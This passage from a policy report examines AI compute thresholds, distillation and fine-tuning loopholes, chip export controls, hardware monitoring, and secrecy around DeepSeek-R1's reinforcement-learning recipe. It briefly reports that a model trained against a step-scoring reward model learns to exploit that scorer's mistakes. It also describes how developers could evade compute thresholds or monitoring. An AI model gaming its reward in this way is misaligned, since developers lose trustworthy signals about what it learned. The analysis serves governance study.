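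How much the small shares matter for a threshold depends on the starting model. The joint article acknowledges that reasoning training works this well only on a strong pretrained model. A regulator that has examined the strong model has already seen most of what a small reasoning-training run can bring out, provided it looked for those abilities. The small run matters mainly when the strong model itself falls below the threshold, as Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 both did.

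Reasoning training also seemed likely to take a larger share of compute among the leading developers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, against four- or fivefold a year for pretraining, and expected the two to meet within about a year. Once reinforcement learning takes a large part of the compute budget, it adds substantially to the total under laws that count it. Followers would still spend little on reasoning training, because they can copy the leaders.

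### Drawing a line for fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos tried to determine when fine-tuning amounts to retraining. They worry that a developer could keep a model just under the threshold and then continue training it under the name of fine-tuning. They propose counting fine-tuning compute only above 15% of the original training compute, so that the rules don't cover the thousands of people who adapt open models.

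The 15% comes from a scaling law, an observed regularity in how a model's error falls as compute grows. In this one, the error at predicting text is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is the training compute. Results from repeated runs vary by about 1%, so they take a 2% fall as the smallest improvement that clearly exceeds chance. The extra compute needed for it is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4% more, which they round up.

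The arithmetic is correct, but the law doesn't show how much a little extra compute can improve reasoning. It describes more pretraining of the same kind, on ordinary text, and tracks error averaged over all text. The s1 team nearly doubled its model's AIME score with 0.0007% more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge such exceptions in a footnote, citing a method that drastically improves performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute.

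Their threshold, like the Commission's one-third test, is best read as guarding against disguised retraining. It may be adequate for that, and the Commission's is twice as high. Neither covers elicitation, and lowering them wouldn't help. To cover s1, a threshold would have to be below a thousandth of a percent of the original model's training compute, and nearly everyone who has ever fine-tuned a model would then have duties meant for the largest companies.

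SB 1047 would instead have treated a copy of a covered model with less than 3 × 10^25 operations of added fine-tuning as a "covered model derivative". The original developer would have had to take reasonable care over derivatives as well as its own release, which would have placed the duty on a company that could afford it. Meta, for example, would have been responsible for cheap changes to Llama 3.1 405B if that model had been above the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule would not have covered changes to models below that threshold, and it would have been hard on developers who publish weights, since they can't supervise the people who download them.

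### Counting the teacher

The third step of the argument is that regulators don't count all the compute behind a model. A student model learns more from each operation if a strong teacher model has prepared its training material, but the student's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The joint article cites DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019 that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Generating synthetic data can also take a large share of compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote so much of the training text for Microsoft's Phi-4 that generating it took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining Phi-4, though the article describes this as an extreme case.

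Reward models, which developers train to score another model's attempts, are another example. Producing and grading millions of attempts takes substantial compute. The joint article says that no current rule counts this compute, though the recital to the AI Act is broad enough that one could argue the Act does.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a company could use distillation to evade a training-compute threshold. It could train a powerful teacher model above the threshold, never sell it, and instead sell a smaller model distilled from it that falls below the threshold. Similar distillation happens without any intent to evade the law, as when Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

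The California Legislature's *SB 53* partly closes this route. It requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, so an unreleased teacher trained with more than 10^26 operations still brings its owner under the law. The route stays open when someone else owns the teacher.

One way to close this gap is to count the compute used across a model's whole ancestry, including the base model, every later round of training, the synthetic data and the teacher models. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two such rules. Under the first, duties would apply to a student model whenever its teacher was above the threshold. Under the second, regulators would assume that distillation cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, so a student trained with 10^24 operations would count roughly as one trained with 10^25.

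These rules work badly for s1. Google doesn't publish the training compute of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, so the s1 team could not have known whether its student inherited any compute. With the tenfold allowance, the finished model would count as 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the European threshold, because its developers had bought 4.7 million tokens of another model's reasoning. That can't be the intended result. The tenfold figure comes from cases such as TinyBERT, in which a teacher shaped most of the student's training, and it doesn't make sense for a fine-tune on 1,000 examples. A rule would need to scale the allowance with the amount of teaching, but nobody has measured how the two are related.

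The accounting rules of Casper and colleagues go in the opposite direction and exempt free open models. Under those rules, the s1 team's total would include only the compute its own project used, which was at most 2.5 × 10^21. Casper and colleagues note that a developer could abuse the exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then downloading it again, so they suggest counting a developer's own open releases from the previous six months.

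Ancestry counting estimates how much ability has gone into a model, whoever paid for it, while the rules of Casper and colleagues measure the resources a developer commands. The second seems the better aim for a filter meant to find developers worth examining. It is also far easier to audit, since a company knows its own bills. However, regulators using it can no longer claim that a model below the threshold is weak.

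Neither way of counting training compute puts R1 over the threshold, because R1 took little compute to train for how capable it was. DeepSeek made its own base model and most of its reasoning data, and the total including R1's ancestors is still only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Frontier models under 10^26

The training compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, which threatens fixed thresholds more than any loophole does. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, almost all the evidence suggests that it falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold, though different statistical assumptions can shift some estimates by close to a factor of ten. If it fell threefold a year, a model that needed 10^26 operations when President Biden signed his order in October 2023 would need about 4 × 10^24 three years later. DeepSeek-V3's compute saving over GPT-4 is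 consistent with a fall of nearly threefold a year.

In December 2026 the effect reached the leading companies. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's compute had typically been too high. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes his remark that many of the models used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

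Most of the year's models from one leading developer fall below SB 53's 10^26 threshold. Europe's threshold, which is ten times lower, probably still covers most of them. The problem was already visible in early 2025, when Anthropic told Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

The word "most" in the statement means that the largest models could still exceed 10^26, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26, it is a frontier developer under Californian law, and its revenue makes it a large one. It would then owe a published safety framework and incident reports, however much compute its other models used. For any Claude below 10^26, it would not have the duties that apply to each new frontier model,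 such as the report due at release. If a larger Claude helped to train a smaller one, the smaller model's own total would leave out that help, which a regulator might count.

The statement also undermines the case for raising the European threshold to 10^26, because a threshold at that level would have missed models at the very front of the field in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) relays a recommendation to raise the threshold to that level and review it regularly, on the ground that it has stayed fixed while frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold does catch more and more models that are no longer exceptional as training runs grow.

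The critics' conclusion would follow if thresholds had to identify individual models, but much less has changed if they are used to identify developers. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. DeepSeek-V3's 3 × 10^24 operations cost about $6 million at rental prices, so 10^26 would cost around $200 million. Anthropic's spending in that quarter would pay for about fifty such runs. That is enough to put Anthropic on a list of companies to examine without counting the operations in each Claude model, and the joint article predicts that frontier abilities will keep appearing first among the biggest spenders.

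The exception is again a company like DeepSeek in January 2025, which had a moderate budget and a model close to the frontier. A spending filter would have missed it for the same reason a compute filter did.

### Other triggers

A revenue test like the $500 million threshold in California and New York exempts small developers, but it doesn't cover any developer whose models fall below the compute threshold. Casper and colleagues would use separate cost and compute triggers, either of which would be enough. Paying experts to write training data costs a lot of money but uses no compute, while generating the data by machine does the reverse. When a developer buys answers from another company's model, the bills are also easier to audit than the operations.

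A threshold can be based directly on a model's ability. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered any model that performed as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test would have adjusted automatically as training became cheaper and applied to a model regardless of the mix of pretraining, distillation and reinforcement learning that produced it. Legislators dropped it from the final version. A benchmark test has a drawback as a first filter, because developers learn whether the law applies only after they have trained the model. A developer that wants to stay under the threshold can also deliberately do badly on the test. The European arrangement combines a compute presumption with a power to designate other models based on benchmarks. This avoids the first problem and can still cover a model like R1, but it works only if the Commission uses the power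 quickly.

Regular revision helps too. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027. According to the joint article, updates probably won't be enough, because changing the threshold would account for steady gains in pretraining efficiency but not for a changing mix of methods whose separate effects nobody understands well.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that the leading companies slow development by agreeing on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan's article is a response to this proposal. Pretraining loss is the average error a model makes in predicting the next token, and a lower loss usually means a stronger base model. Loss has an advantage over compute because it improves when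 algorithms or data improve. But, as Kaplan notes, it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Turning Qwen2.5-32B into s1 doesn't change its pretraining loss, so a limit on loss is even worse than a limit on total compute at catching cheap reasoning gains.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose counting compute per company instead of per model. Each company would log all its GPU-hours by workload, with the user, the model and the data, and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. The log would therefore include the compute used for a teacher model or a long series of fine-tunes. They concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, and estimate that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. The scheme is meant for a handful of very large companies, so it would not cover a group with 16 rented GPUs.

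California may be moving away from thresholds altogether. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a November 2026 state report, which proposed that the government set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. If the standards do apply to every company, the state will soon have to decide what it expects from ten researchers with a $20 training run, and it will need some version of a threshold again.

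Every rule that uses compute also depends on developers reporting it honestly. Ansari found that the European, American and British authorities all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means to check them or to detect an undeclared training run.

None of these triggers will detect someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model for the price of a meal. The last developer a regulator can realistically reach is the one that publishes the weights, so the tests it runs before publication matter. A developer that tests an open-weight model for dangerous abilities only in its released form will understate them, just as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's AIME score before the s1 fine-tune understated what the model could do afterwards. Adding a cheap fine-tune to the evaluation costs almost nothing compared with the model itself, although experts would need some time to assemble suitable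 examples for, say, hacking or biology.

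## Control of chips and of the compute used to run models

Governments can also act earlier, by controlling who may buy advanced GPUs. This affects what people train and run without requiring anyone to examine a model. No realistic chip rule would stop a fine-tuning run as small as s1's, but that final step uses the least compute. Pretraining base models and large-scale reinforcement learning use far more, and the finished model needs compute each time someone uses it.

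Cheap fine-tuning can replace reinforcement learning when a teacher model's reasoning traces are available, but it doesn't lower the cost of pretraining or of running a model.

### One GPU and a thousand GPUs

An open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, the size of s1, can run on one Nvidia H100. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, or 6.4 × 10^10 operations. At its peak of 10^15 operations per second, the chip could write about 15,600 tokens a second. Real speeds are much lower, because the chip is idle most of the time while weights and earlier text arrive from memory. This estimate assumes that the chip writes 1,000 tokens a second in total across a few dozen simultaneous answers, and that each reasoning trace is 10,000 tokens long. The true speed could be half or double the assumed one, depending on the software and on how far the user compresses the weights.

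1,000 × 86,400 seconds = 86.4 million tokens a day, or 8,640 long traces.

A thousand GPUs would generate 8.64 million traces a day. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists an H100 at $2.73 an hour in October 2026. That is $66 a day per GPU, or less than a cent for each long trace.

The table compares this with other jobs. The training rows use the GPU-hours given earlier for s1, DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3.

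| Job | One GPU | A thousand GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Write 1,000 traces as long as s1's training examples | 1.3 hours | 5 seconds |
| Run the s1 fine-tune | 7 hours | 25 seconds |
| Make 1,000 attempts at each of 30 AIME problems | 3.5 days | 5 minutes |
| Write 10 long traces for each of a million people | 3.2 years | 28 hours |
| Post-train R1 | 17 years | 6 days |
| Pretrain a 32-billion-weight base model | 132 years | 48 days |

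The table only divides up GPU time, so it makes using a single GPU look more practical than it is. A model of this size doesn't fit on one H100 during ordinary training, so even the s1 run needs several.

An individual with a few hundred dollars can do the first three jobs. The last three need a data centre, but a thousand GPUs is a small data centre by current standards, and a funded startup could rent that many for a week.

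Test-time compute therefore limits how much someone can do with a downloaded model more than it limits how well the model can do a single task. One GPU can make thousands of attempts at a problem, but running a service for a city or attacking thousands of networks at once takes a lot of hardware or a lot of time. Larger open models cost more to start using, but the limit is still mainly on scale. DeepSeek-V3 uses few of its weights for any one token, but all 671 billion must be in memory, and at one byte each they don't fit on eight H100s. Renting ten H100s costs about $27 an hour.

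### Ord's argument about run-time compute

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that several policies stop working as intended if developers get further gains by letting models compute for longer at run time. He wrote it three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, when reports from leading companies suggested that pretraining runs much larger than GPT-4's were bringing only modest gains.

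He uses a rule of thumb to convert between the two kinds of compute, counting in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of run-time compute.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and a user gives it 10,000 times the usual run-time compute. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs about as well as one trained with 10^27 operations, though its training compute is below every threshold now in law. Ord thinks adding run-time compute to the total wouldn't fix the rule, because thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, and run-time compute depends on how each user runs the model.

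The same shift makes released weights matter less. Ord approximates the compute that a model takes over its lifetime as

C ≈ ND + C_post + dNI,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, C_post the post-training compute, d the number of questions people ask and I the number of tokens per answer. A developer who publishes weights has paid for ND and C_post on everyone's behalf. Each user still pays for running the model. If most of the ability comes from a large I, a download contains only the cheaper part of it, and so do stolen weights. With a hundred times more computation per answer, the GPU that wrote 8,640 long traces a day would finish 86.

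For GPT-4-sized models, Ord assumes 10^12 parameters (N), 10^13 training tokens (D) and 1,000 tokens per question (I), so it takes about 10 billion questions for the compute used on answers to exceed pretraining compute. A user with a single question could generate trillions of tokens before total compute rose noticeably. Chip shortages therefore hurt a company with millions of customers but hardly affect a person with one hard problem. This weakens Ord's reassurance about open weights in cases where a single answer is dangerous.

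Ord's own main doubt is that many ways of using more run-time compute stop helping after a while, and researchers have to find better methods before more compute is useful again. He thought they were finding them quickly. OpenAI had just shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

### The reply on plateaus

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require supervision of those above 10^22, and ban post-training above 10^23. The s1 run used about 2,000 times less compute than the supervision threshold. At Epoch AI's estimate of up to 6 × 10^23 operations, R1's reinforcement learning would have been banned.

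The team published a reply to Ord, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by Ruiloba Portilla (2026), a fellow who does not speak for the institute. He writes that on GPQA, MATH and a mock AIME, a model without reasoning would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. He doesn't show how the figure was derived, and reasoning helps most on tests of this kind. If the figure holds, a regulator could account for reasoning by setting thresholds ten times lower, whereas Ord's example would require lowering them by a factor of nearly a thousand.

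He then grouped public benchmark results by training compute and by the number of tokens each model wrote. In every half-year, scores levelled off beyond some token count, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token count. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his token counts give a ratio of 14, or about 1.2 orders.

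Either number nearly agrees with Ord. A factor of 0.7 means that one order of magnitude of training compute is worth 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 orders of run-time compute. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree about how far a user can keep substituting run-time compute for training compute. Ord's example continues the substitution for four orders of magnitude, but Ruiloba Portilla finds that published models stop benefiting sooner. The s1 experiment fits Ruiloba Portilla's finding, since inserting "Wait" stopped helping after about six times.

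The reply has two gaps. The number of tokens a model can use productively has been growing on AIME and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, so today's plateau is not a fixed limit. He also left out repeated attempts, where a program runs a model many times and picks the best answer. OpenAI raised o1's score on the AIME from 74% to 93% this way, and anyone with a rented GPU and a way of checking answers can do the same. His data do support the narrower claim that a weak model with a huge run-time budget usually remains worse than a strong one.

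The exchange also varies by task. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more from each extra token.

### When the extra computation goes into training

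Ord reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about weights for the case where developers use long reasoning to train the next model. His precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Its network suggested moves by something like intuition. A search program called the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and the combination played much better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the cycle with the improved network.

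After 40 days the program had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were rated a little over 3,000. The network alone, without any search, was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional, because its weights had been trained on the results of millions of searches.

If language models can improve in this way, the developer does the extra computation once, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the benefit at ordinary running cost. That makes released weights more important. This had already happened on a small scale by early 2025, with the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Ord doesn't know whether many rounds would work for language models. He worries that companies could run several rounds in private, because the European rules require oversight only when a developer puts a model on the market.

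Ruiloba Portilla concedes more on this point. Outsiders can't observe whether companies run such a loop, but he finds that the cost of completing a fixed set of benchmarks at a given level has been falling about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold without one outlying group. If prices are falling because less compute is needed, a service that fills a thousand GPUs today would need fewer than 40 a year from now at the slower rate. A chip shortage would then only temporarily limit large-scale use of any given level of ability.

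### The export-control debate after DeepSeek-R1

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. R1 started an argument over whether the policy had failed, and the s1 result a week later seemed to strengthen the critics' case.

The best case against the controls starts with a company subject to them, which roughly matched o1 within months, on hardware that American officials meant to be inferior and with post-training that cost less than $300,000. Anyone could then copy the reasoning ability for tens of dollars. If shortages mainly push Chinese engineers to do more with less, and guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, the United States gives up sales and influence for very little. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which had billions of dollars at stake, was still making the commercial argument in April 2026. According to Technopolis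 News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

Defenders of the controls answer that R1 was cheap only as an addition to V3, the model it was built on. DeepSeek had already spent about $6 million on pretraining V3, not counting experiments, and had trained it on H800s, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell there until the US tightened the rules in October 2023. Defenders therefore see R1 as evidence of a loophole. They also argue that better methods don't replace chips, since a company with ten times the hardware can use the same method on a larger model. And because reasoning models use more compute per answer, they argue, a country's stock of chips limits how many people, companies and military units can use them at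 once.

The last point seems to me the strongest, and the worked example supports it. Export controls can limit how much reasoning a country runs and how soon its companies can pretrain a better model, but they can't keep the ability to reason out of the country when the weights are free and the fine-tune takes seven GPU-hours. Nobody has shown how large the effect is. Chinese models trailed American ones by several months in 2026, but we can't observe what the gap would have been without export controls.

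### US controls in late 2026

The United States both loosened and tightened its controls on chips and compute during 2026. In January the Commerce Department loosened them through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. Among other conditions, shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and the buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

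Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, who had just replaced Huang as interim chief, gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

The same week, the government also restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent chips in other countries instead of importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the seller knows will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Because officials consider smuggling through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil a particular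 risk, the rule also requires licences to send the chips to those countries, with an exemption for American companies.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones. That many could generate 6.5 million long traces a day, match the compute used for R1's post-training in eight days, or pretrain a model like Olmo 3 in about nine weeks. The rule is aimed at work near the frontier, and most of the work this report describes needs less compute than the threshold.

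The November rule also formally withdrew regulations from January 2025 that had never been enforced and that included export controls on some model weights. Congress may add more rules on hardware. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

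### Monitoring a 7-GPU-hour job

If chip rules can't prevent a small fine-tune, monitoring might detect it. Ansari assessed how close 20 hardware-level mechanisms are to being usable, and several would register a job like s1's fine-tune without revealing what the job was.

Cloud companies already keep the most useful records, because they need them for billing. They know who the customer is, which chips the customer used and for how long. A repeat of the s1 run on rented chips would be recorded as 16 H100s for 26 minutes, which wouldn't stand out. The revoked Executive Order 14110 asked for reports on clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, about 6,000 times the speed of 16 H100s. Another proposal would have providers issue warnings when a customer's accumulated use reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. Even if the provider counted every chip at its peak speed, a warning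 at 1% of the European threshold would come only after about 4,000 runs like s1's.

Classifiers can also infer what a customer is doing from power draw, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests, they recognised AI training 95% of the time across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Even a correct classification wouldn't help much, because companies routinely fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, and the signals don't show which weights the customer loaded or what the examples taught.

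Electricity meters are no use for detecting a training run as small as s1's. At about 700 watts per chip, that run used about 5 kilowatt-hours, as much as an oven uses in a couple of hours. BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during its training.

A tamper-proof meter on the chip would count operations exactly, but it doesn't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one and four more years to deploy it widely enough. The count would not distinguish a fine-tune from ordinary use, because the s1 run took roughly 4.5 × 10^18 operations, about as many as the single GPU in the worked example performs in 20 hours of answering questions.

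Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would have exporters verify, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chip, that their products have not ended up in a forbidden country. The industry's trade association called the tracking "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a congressman's account that Nvidia staff told him they could do it. The bill's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), concerns only whether a chip has been "illegally diverted", so an approved chip in an approved building could run any fine-tuned model its owner chose.

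A developer could in principle use security features already built into the H100 to prove what a job did without revealing the data. Those features don't yet work across many GPUs, and they are useful only if the developer wants to provide that proof.

Monitoring works much better on large jobs. Pretraining a model like Olmo 3 takes a thousand GPUs in one place for seven weeks, which the provider can hardly miss. Detecting pretraining is becoming less certain, though, because startups have pretrained models of up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. For the 7-GPU-hour job, the billing record is mainly useful afterwards, to an investigator who already has a name or a date. Fine-tuning a smaller model on a gaming GPU at home leaves no billing record.

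## Keeping reinforcement-learning recipes secret

Export controls and monitoring act on hardware, but developers can also withhold the knowledge of how to use it, as OpenAI did when it released o1 without publishing its training method. How useful this secrecy is depends on which part of a method a developer hides and what it hopes to gain. Many people concluded that it is pointless after DeepSeek published a method that gave similar scores about four months after o1's release.

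A company that hides a method to stay ahead needs to hide it only from a few strong rivals. A company that hides a method to earn money from it must hide it from anyone who could undercut the product. A government or cautious company that wants to slow the spread of a dangerous ability has a much harder task, because secrecy fails once a single group finds the method and publishes it.

### The parts of a recipe

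A recipe is everything another team would need to repeat a training result. According to Epoch AI, most leading developers disclosed little about how they train reasoning models, and DeepSeek is the main exception. But DeepSeek published some parts of the R1 recipe far more fully than others.

| Part | What it is | What DeepSeek published |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | the rule that turns scores into changes to the weights | the full formula |
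| Reward and verifier | what earns a score, and the program that checks it | the rules |
| Task environments | the problems, with the tests or simulated computers the model works in | counts and descriptions by subject |
| Data | example answers for the fine-tuning stages | counts, average lengths and a few examples |
| Order of stages | which kind of training follows which | a complete diagram |
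| Settings | learning rate, attempts per problem, length limits and so on | most of the main ones |
| Infrastructure | software that writes, checks and learns from attempts on hundreds of GPUs | a short description |

A paper can give an algorithm in one line and the order of training stages in one diagram, but it can't contain the environments, data and infrastructure, which are large files and working software. DeepSeek writes in *DeepSeek-R1* that it has released its training data, but the address it gives is the placeholder "xxx".

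The published numbers also leave the training set unclear. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions counting repeats. DeepSeek calls this 1.6 passes over the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions, but it lists only about 80,000 reasoning problems. Anyone trying to repeat the run exactly would have to guess which questions it used.

### What the o1 announcement gave away

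OpenAI withheld nearly all of the o1 recipe, but a rival could still learn a good deal from its post. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, showed that more of it helped, and called the training "highly data-efficient". It also published some of o1-preview's reasoning, so readers could see what a successful trace looked like.

The most valuable information was that the approach worked. Suppose a method would be worth $50 million to a company, a serious attempt costs $10 million, and the company estimates a 10% chance of success. The expected gain is 0.1 × $50 million − $10 million = −$5 million, so the company doesn't try. If a competitor's results raise the estimate to 80%, the expected gain becomes 0.8 × $50 million − $10 million = $30 million.

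OpenAI did withhold useful knowledge of which approaches don't work. DeepSeek tried training a second model to score each step of the reasoning. It found that steps are hard to define and harder to judge, and that the model being trained learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes. It also tried the kind of tree search that AlphaGo used, but text offers far more possible continuations than a board game does. If OpenAI had published its method, DeepSeek might have skipped both.

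DeepSeek probably needed more than four months, because its researchers had already developed their reinforcement-learning algorithm and were using it on mathematics before o1 appeared. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, so it kept the project quiet for longer than the method stayed exclusive after the announcement.

To check whether its method depended on text that o1 had written, DeepSeek also used it to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. So the method can produce reasoning without o1 text to imitate. R1 itself is weaker evidence of this, because the web pages used to pretrain its base model included many answers written by OpenAI models.

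### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3, without first fine-tuning it on example answers.

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, 512 attempts in all. A prompt told it to reason first and then answer.
2. A program gave one reward for a correct result and another, with equal weight, for keeping to the required format.
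3. Each attempt received a score A, calculated like ReasonMaxxer's weights from the rewards of its group of 16. An attempt therefore scored well only if it did better than the model's other attempts at the same question.
4. An update to the weights made the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less probable.

The algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. In its fourth step it maximises the average of

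min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD.

Here ρ is the ratio of a token's probability under the updated weights to its probability under the weights that generated it. The clip function keeps ρ within set limits, so raising a good token's probability past the upper limit in one update adds nothing to the objective. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps, and β sets the size of the penalty.

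The formula alone doesn't determine which settings work. Researchers commonly set ε to 0.2, which caps the ratio at 1.2. DeepSeek set it to 10 when training R1, for a cap of 11, and reports that a lower value can cut off the learning signal for many tokens, while a higher one can make training unstable. A team with only the formula might have tried 0.2 and decided the method was weak.

Infrastructure mattered as much. The run took 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, or about 69 seconds per step. The software generated 8,192 attempts at a time, enough for 16 steps, so it had to generate, check and learn from a new batch about every 18 minutes, using a model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek ran the answer checks alongside other work to avoid leaving the GPUs idle.

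Accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run, and to 86.7% when the answer was chosen by a vote among several attempts. On the hardest level of the MATH collection, it rose from about 55% to 90%. DeepSeek also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in the traces and found five to seven times as many by the end. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common after about step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a habit the model discovered, but DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. The longer limit may explain part of the increase in these words, and DeepSeek credits it with a jump in accuracy.

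### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but it mixed Chinese and English in its traces, wrote unclearly and often ignored instructions. DeepSeek therefore returned to the base model and built R1 in four stages. The last column shows Arena-Hard, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to chat requests.

| Model | Training that produced it | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Arena-Hard |
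|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 75.8 | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | base model fine-tuned on a few thousand readable traces | 59.0 | 66.1 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 after reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | base model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Dev3 after more reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 92.3 |

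The readable traces came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept those with correct answers, then had human annotators and its V3 model rewrite them in a conversational style. In the next stage, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the user's language, which made the traces more readable but slightly lowered coding scores. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and mainly improved R1 as a chat assistant. Only the final 400 used rewards from models that predict human preferences.

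The third stage is the most revealing because it transferred the results of reinforcement learning, through text alone, to a model that had never undergone it. DeepSeek fine-tuned the untouched base model on a set of examples that included about 600,000 reasoning traces from a checkpoint of the earlier reinforcement learning. The model reached 78.1% on the AIME, level with R1-Zero. Anyone with those examples and the base model could have achieved this without the reinforcement-learning algorithm, settings or infrastructure.

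Renting the GPUs at $2 an hour each would have cost $294,000: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1. This total excludes the roughly $6 million for pretraining V3, as well as the cost of the two failed approaches, trials on a smaller model, the annotators and the researchers.

R1 scored slightly higher than o1's published result on the 2024 AIME (79.8% against 74.4%) and lower on GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 77.3%). On the 2025 AIME, which took place after DeepSeek had finished R1, it solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%.

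### Rediscovery, small models and departing staff

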